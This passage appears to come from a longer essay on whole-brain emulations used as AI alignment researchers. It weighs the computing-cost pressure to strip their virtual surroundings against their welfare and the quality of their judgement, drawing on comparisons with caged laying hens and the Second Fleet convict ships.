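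Asking more copies would not solve the problem, because copies who live in the same kind of room could all make the same mistake, as could the many versions of the user in Leake's plan. Their agreement would make outsiders more confident in the wrong answer. To guard against this, some copies would need to work in better surroundings, or people outside would need to reach their own view before reading the copies' answer.

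Thin surroundings are therefore least risky for work that someone else can check completely, such as a formal proof that a computer verifies. If the researcher's thinking has got worse, the proof will fail or take longer, and the operator will notice. There is no such check on which theorem the researcher chooses to prove, so a researcher who makes that choice needs better surroundings than one who only writes the proof.

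## Whether cost pressure would push operators too far

An operator with a fixed computing budget can use it for better surroundings or for more copies. Removing the surroundings increases total output only if the extra copies produce more than all the copies together lose by working without surroundings.

Suppose the simulated body and surroundings cost r times as much to run as the brain, and each copy loses a fraction L of its output without them. Removing them lets the same budget run 1 + r times as many copies and multiplies total output by (1 + r)(1 − L). The operator gains only if L is less than r/(1 + r).

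The table works this out for several estimates of the brain's computing needs, with the body and surroundings held at 5×10^14 FLOPS.

| Brain (FLOPS) | Cost of body and surroundings relative to the brain | Copies without them, for every 10,000 with them | Largest loss per copy worth accepting | The same loss in a ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.05% | 10,005 | 0.05% | 18 seconds |
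| 10^17 | 0.5% | 10,050 | 0.5% | 3 minutes |
| 10^16 | 5% | 10,500 | 4.8% | 29 minutes |
| 10^15 | 50% | 15,000 | 33% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

If emulating a brain takes 10^18 FLOPS, losing twenty seconds of a researcher's work a day to an unpleasant room costs the operator more than running a pleasant one. If it takes only 10^15, stripping down the virtual office could save money even if every researcher lost three hours a day. Office workers in headsets typed 8% slower, and a loss that large would make stripping a mistake in every row of the table except the last.

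The model favors stripping because it assumes that extra copies are as useful as the first ones. In research they often aren't, since two copies of one person tend to have the same ideas. If total output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, 50% more copies would produce 22% more output, and stripping would no longer increase total output once it made each copy 18% less productive.

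An operator can also simplify the virtual world without removing it. Suppose a convincing world takes half as much computing power as the brain, and a game-quality office takes a twentieth. Switching from the convincing world to the office lets the operator run 43% more copies on the same hardware, which raises total output unless each copy's output falls by 30% or more. Removing the office and leaving only text allows just 5% more copies, so it raises total output only if each copy's output falls by less than 4.8%. An operator trying to maximize output would therefore often choose a plain office, and would choose text alone only if it barely harmed the work.

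### When the pressure would grow

Cheaper chips would not change these ratios, because they would lower the cost of the brain and the room by the same proportion. The pressure would grow only if brain software became efficient faster than graphics and physics software. If brain software doubled in efficiency every year and graphics and physics software every two years, the cost of the surroundings relative to the brain would double every two years. Starting from 0.05%, it would reach 5% after about 13 years and 50% after about 20.

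Early emulations will probably be expensive and inefficient, so their operators would have little reason to economise on the virtual office. Operators would be more tempted to do so later, when emulated brains are cheap and they can run many more of them.

Before then, an operator looking for savings would look at the brain model, which uses almost all the computation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe several ways to reduce its computation. A simulation advances in small timesteps, and doubling their length typically halves the computation. An engineer can also divide each neuron into fewer compartments or store each synapse's strength less precisely. At 10^18 FLOPS, doubling the timestep would nearly double the number of copies, while removing the whole virtual world would add one copy for every 2,000.

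These savings carry risks. Too long a timestep can make simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not. Linssen and Koene warn that low-cost emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some not found in nature. They don't show which savings would cause these disorders, but a pleasant office would do little to help if the brain model were too crude. Making the brain cheaper to run also makes the surroundings a larger share of the remaining cost, so operators would be more tempted to cut them next.

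### Harm that arrives too late to count

The break-even rule protects a researcher only from losses that the operator notices and bears. Suppose removing the virtual surroundings lets the operator run 50% more copies, but each copy works normally for six months and then falls to a fifth of normal output. Over a year, each copy does the equivalent of 7.2 months' normal work. Even with 50% more copies, total output is 10% lower than with good surroundings, so the operator keeps the surroundings.

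If the operator instead resets every copy after six months, the decline never appears in the accounts. Output is then 50% higher without the virtual room than with it, apart from the work lost when copies forget. The operator no longer needs the researchers' minds to last longer than six months, even though they are no more durable than before. The same is true if the operator ends each copy at six months, or retires it and leaves someone else to look after it.

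In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) take this logic further with a story about Emma, a fictional emulation assembled from thousands of people's brain scans. Running her while she sleeps costs money, so the company that owns her returns her to a rested state instead. It finds that for many bureaucratic tasks she works best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday. The company can then reuse the memory of one holiday for thousands of working days. They say the story is not a prediction, but each step would make commercial sense for an operator that cared only about output.

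Some harm doesn't show in the copy's output or affect the operator. If an emulated researcher's values drifted and it gave bad advice about an AI's goals, the consequences might not appear until years after the copy and the project had ended.

### What egg production leaves out

Farmers have long faced a similar choice with laying hens, whose output is easy to count. According to Widowski, North American standards for cage space are based mainly on studies of egg production, stress and mortality. Hens with less than about 465 square centimetres each lay fewer eggs and are more likely to die.

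WATTAgNet's *In support of layer cages* draws the stronger conclusion that 70 square inches (about 450 square centimetres) can't be uncomfortable, because egg production and survival would suffer if it were. But in an experiment reported in Canadian Poultry Magazine, hens with less space laid and survived as well as those with more, although differences in their feathers and feet suggested that their welfare might be worse. Widowski, who led the work, recommended at least 581 square centimetres for these birds.

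A building with a fixed cage area holds 25% more hens at 465 square centimetres each than at 581. Ignoring the cost of feed and birds, the extra crowding is profitable until each hen lays 20% fewer eggs. The situation is similar for emulated researchers whose brains are cheap to run, because the virtual room is then a large part of the cost. *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* reports that the overwhelming majority of the world's 7.5 billion laying hens are still in conventional cages, so competition has not led most farmers to provide much comfort.

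Research probably depends on a person's state of mind much more than laying depends on a hen's, so the comparison may overstate how much an emulation could suffer without its work getting worse. But it shows why an operator would need a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on output. Instead of feathers and feet, the operator might check how a researcher sleeps, whether it still makes jokes, what it does on a free day, and how it talks about people outside.

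### The same flaw in every copy

The danger that copies in one kind of room will all make the same mistake reduces the value of having more of them.

Suppose each researcher misses one dangerous flaw in ten. If their mistakes were independent, three researchers would all miss the same flaw once in a thousand cases. But suppose half the misses come from a blind spot that the room has produced in every copy. All three would then miss about one flaw in twenty, or fifty times as many, and adding a thousand more copies would barely help. The extra copies an operator can run by removing the surroundings would therefore do little to catch the dangerous flaws that all the copies tend to miss.

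The break-even point also depends on whether a wrong answer does harm. In the case most favourable to removing the surroundings, the operator runs 50% more copies with no loss of ordinary output, but there is a 10% chance that the change corrupts the judgement of every copy. If corrupted work is merely useless, the operator still gets 35% more value on average. If it does harm worth more than three and a half times the value of a sound answer from the original team, removing the surroundings is a mistake. Bad advice about the goals of a powerful AI could easily do more harm than that.

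Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weak points, then use what worked against all the other copies. An outsider who stole one copy of a lonely researcher could learn how to persuade the rest.

An operator could protect against some of this by keeping a tenth of the copies in good surroundings and comparing their conclusions with everyone else's. Even if those surroundings took half as much computing as the brain, this would reduce the number of copies by only about 5%. The comparison would reveal blind spots caused by the surroundings, but not those the person had before the scan.

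### Races and unfinished interfaces

On the earlier assumptions, a good sensory interface would take three years and $300 million to build. That is under 2% of one year's computing bill for a thousand researchers at 10^18 FLOPS, so cost is a weak reason not to build one. A project that expected a rival, or a dangerous AI, within a year might still skip it to save time.

Good planning would remove much of this pressure. Scanning the first brain could take ten years, and engineers could build and test most of the interface in that time. But only a running emulation can report that its hands feel wrong, so some of the work has to wait until the end, when delay is most frustrating. The first emulations therefore face the greatest risk of an unfinished interface, even though saving on running costs makes least sense for them.

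Speed could also give an operator a reason to remove surroundings that cost almost nothing. Linssen and Koene expect operators to compete on how fast they can run an emulation. If the brain model could run at a thousand times normal speed but the body and room could run at only eight hundred, removing them would make the researcher 25% faster. The operator would still get more work overall as long as the researcher's output per subjective day fell by less than 20%.

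A company in a race may argue that if it slows down to treat its emulations well, a less scrupulous rival will win and treat them worse. Bradley and Saad object that this reasoning helps create the race, because every company that acts on it gives the others more reason to hurry. They accept that their objection may not settle the matter, since the ethics of technological races are difficult, but they think the leading company has a special duty not to make the race worse.

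Competitive pressure is a weak excuse for poor surroundings. An operator that saves 0.05% of its computing by removing good surroundings gains less than five hours a year. Skipping three years of engineering, however, could change who finishes first.

### What might hold an operator back

The strongest restraint is that comfort would be cheap, at least at first. In most of the cases above, an operator that wanted only the most research for its money would keep the virtual office. Selecting people who stay well in plain surroundings would also help. But those people might also rarely complain, and the operator would then lose an early warning that their mental health was declining.

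An operator's reputation matters most before the scan. A leading scientist deciding whether to give up a living body would want to know how earlier emulations were doing, and might insist on talking to them. An operator with a bad record could struggle to recruit good scientists. But once one person has agreed, the operator can make any number of copies without persuading anyone else. If the project is sealed, the public may also never learn how the copies live.

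The researchers would have some bargaining power, because it is hard to tell whether slow progress comes from low effort or a difficult problem. A team that resented its conditions could quietly do less work. But the operator could reset the team to a time before the grievance, or replace it with copies of someone more obliging. Bostrom and Shulman warn that demand for compliant workers could turn one unusually compliant person into an enormous exploited underclass.

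Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, analyses this dependence using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulation depends in this way on its operator for its surroundings and continued existence. Chomanski suggests that emulations could pay competing agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the protection was poor. People could also sign up with an agency before their scan.

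Signing up beforehand is the more promising option for an alignment project. Its first researchers would be rare specialists with a strong position until they agreed, so they could demand a decent world, regular outside contact and the right to stop. Buying protection later would be harder, because Hanson's emulations earn little more than the cost of their hardware and a researcher in a sealed setting can't contact a competing agency. Linssen and Koene add that moving an emulation may be difficult if its software is closely tied to one operator's hardware.

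### Convict ships to New South Wales

Britain's transport of convicts to Australia is a test of how both reputation and cost pressure affect contractors. According to *Contracts and convicts* (Donaldson, 2017), the government reimbursed William Richards, the contractor for the First Fleet of 1787, for allowed expenses up to a limit. Richards hoped for repeat business and seems to have had humanitarian motives too. He spent more on good provisions than his contract required, and the governor sailed with the fleet and oversaw the voyage. About 5.4% of the convicts died.

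The First Fleet was expensive, so the government gave the contract for most of the Second Fleet to the lowest bidder, the slave-trading firm Camden, Calvert & King. According to Botany Bay Men's *Two Ships Too Many*, the firm received a flat £17 17s 6d for each convict who boarded, whether or not the convict arrived, and could sell any food left over. Its ships stopped once on the way and took 160 days, while the First Fleet had stopped three times and taken 250.

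Of roughly 1,000 convicts who sailed in 1790, 267 died at sea and at least 150 died soon after landing. Conditions were worst on the *Neptune*, where 158 of the 499 on board died during the voyage and only 72 landed in decent health. *Australia's Death Fleet* (Sturgess 2025) puts the death rate among the ship's men at about 50%, presumably counting those who died ashore.

In terms of the break-even model, Camden, Calvert & King kept everything it saved on living conditions and bore none of the loss. An emulation project that judged itself by its research would be more like Richards. But if the project rented its researchers from a hosting company that charged per copy, the host would be in Camden, Calvert & King's position and could remove the researchers' virtual surroundings whenever the customer was unlikely to notice.

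Concern for its reputation did little to restrain the firm. The government had hired the firm for the Third Fleet before the news became public, and never fined or prosecuted it. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulated researcher would live through 160 days, the length of that voyage, in under four hours, so an operator could finish many runs before anyone outside read the first complaint.

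The contract also imposed heavy fines for escapes, and the crew put troublesome prisoners in leg restraints made for the slave trade. A sponsor that punished leaks severely but ignored loneliness would give an operator a similar reason to cut off a researcher's contact with outsiders.

Better contracts and supervision eventually reduced deaths on convict ships. Botany Bay Men's *Transportation Contracts* describes how the government began to base part of the payment on how many convicts landed alive. Officials also inspected convicts' health before boarding and posted the ration list where prisoners could read it and protest if they got less. Deaths fell to 2–3% between 1801 and 1815, and later to about 1%. *Convict Transportation to New South Wales, 1787–1849* (Sturgess, Rahman and Argyrous, 2018) dates the largest improvement to 1800, after the government began to supervise the ships' surgeons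 more closely.

An operator could post an emulation's entitlements on the wall just as easily. Paying for good outcomes would be harder, because nobody can count the researchers whose judgement is still sound the way an official on the dock can count surviving convicts. Supervision is therefore both more important and more difficult for emulations than it was for convicts.

### What operators would owe the researchers

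Several philosophers argue that an emulated researcher's wellbeing matters for the researcher's own sake, not only because it affects the work. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His broader advice, as reported by BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. In an earlier talk, covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, he said that operators might have to improve a virtual world that was too boring.

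Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that anyone who creates a digital mind with moral status must consider its welfare, and that the mind should be likely to approve of having been created. They add that nobody should create a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because an operator might have engineered that approval. By that standard, altering an emulated researcher to be content in an empty room would not show that the room was acceptable.

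Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that the owners of Emma, an emulation, commit while making her safe and useful, including destroying copies, causing suffering, deceiving her, watching her constantly, exploiting her and confining her. Several of these are standard safety measures, so aligning an emulation can conflict with treating it well. Sealed alignment projects would face the same conflict, because isolating the researchers from a hostile AI also prevents them from leaving.

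Good surroundings would solve only part of this. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom the prison allows, and they would say the same of a sealed virtual world. A scanned volunteer can agree to the confinement beforehand, whereas Emma had no earlier self to ask. But the volunteer might change their mind after a month inside, and their consent would mean little if the operator then ignored or reset them.

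Emulations may not be conscious, but even a small chance that they have interests like ours matters on a large scale. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests match an ordinary person's below 1%. A thousand researchers running for a year at a thousand times normal speed would live a million subjective years in total, so a 1% chance that their interests match an ordinary person's is equivalent, on average, to 10,000 years of human life.

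They also consider whether an operator could make up for harm by giving an emulation plenty of pleasure. They doubt that pleasure cancels a wrong, and they doubt that operators would provide it, since many people buy the cheapest meat instead of paying more for animals that lived well. The comparison with meat is weaker if good surroundings add 0.05% to the cost rather than 50%, because few people would object to paying an extra cent for a $20 steak.

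In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that an emulation destroyed and restored from a backup suffers a "partial" death, which may not seem as bad as an ordinary one because it loses only the memories formed since the backup. On this view, a reset that erases an afternoon might be acceptable. Erasing eight months to remove a depression would take away much more, including friendships and work the researcher valued.

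### What a minimum standard would cost

Linssen and Koene suggest that rules on the minimum quality of an emulation could work like human rights law, and that an operator could be liable if running one too crudely for too long damaged it. They focus mainly on the brain model, but a standard could also cover the body and surroundings. It might require a responsive body, a varied world, company, a daily cycle of light and some way to stop. Measuring only output would repeat the problem with the hens, so the standard would also need tests of mood, personality and attitudes to other people.

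Linssen and Koene recommend a wide range of tests, from memory and planning to social understanding. They think the first should come immediately after the upload, before the person has time to change in response to their new situation. They consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient.

On the earlier assumption about chip rental, giving each of a thousand researchers a full body and surroundings would cost about $8.8 million a year at normal speed. This standard would hardly affect the budget if each brain needed 10^18 FLOPS, but at 10^15 it would add 50% to the cost of running the brains. A rule that applied to every operator would matter more in the 10^15 case, because a single operator that met the standard voluntarily could run only two-thirds as many copies as rivals with the same budget.

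Time off could cost much more than a virtual body and surroundings, because the brain uses as much computing during leisure as during work. If running a brain takes 10^18 FLOPS, one extra hour of leisure a day, beyond the rest that improves the work, would cost about $730,000 per researcher a year, or 83 times as much as the body and surroundings. If it takes 10^15, the extra hour would cost about $1,100 a year, and the body and surroundings would cost eight times as much. So while brains are expensive to run, an operator under cost pressure is more likely to cut leisure than surroundings, and a standard that covered only surroundings would not prevent this.

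Bradley and Saad's suggestions range from a worldwide pause on advanced systems to legal protection and taxes. One tax would depend on how strongly a system shows signs of moral status and how badly its owner treats it. A tax of $8,760 a year on each stripped emulation would cancel what its operator saved by stripping it, if it ran at normal speed. The tax would have to rise with the emulation's speed, and an operator could still avoid paying by hiding the practice.

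Chomanski doubts that official protection would work well. Interest groups might capture a licensing system. Several studies have found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. Sandberg suggests that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection over it, but somebody would still have to enforce this. These warnings are fair, although the convict ships show that supervision can succeed when officials have a clear duty and the power to act on it.

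Bostrom and Shulman think worker-safety rules may one day have to apply inside privately owned computers. The inspector they describe would be a digital mind with full access to the hardware. It would report any crime it found, then discard its other memories to protect legitimate secrets. If the inspector were itself an emulation, one day of its time per researcher each year would cost about $48,000 at 10^18 FLOPS. That is more than five times the yearly cost of running the researcher's surroundings, but less than 0.3% of the yearly cost of running the researcher's brain.

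A visitor who met a researcher for one day might not notice that it had changed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later modifications to it. An operator could check the effects of a virtual office in the same way, by waking the version of the researcher saved on the first day and letting it spend a day with the version that had lived there for a year. The earlier version would share many of the later one's blind spots, but it would be an unusually good judge of value drift, meaning changes to its values that it would not have endorsed.
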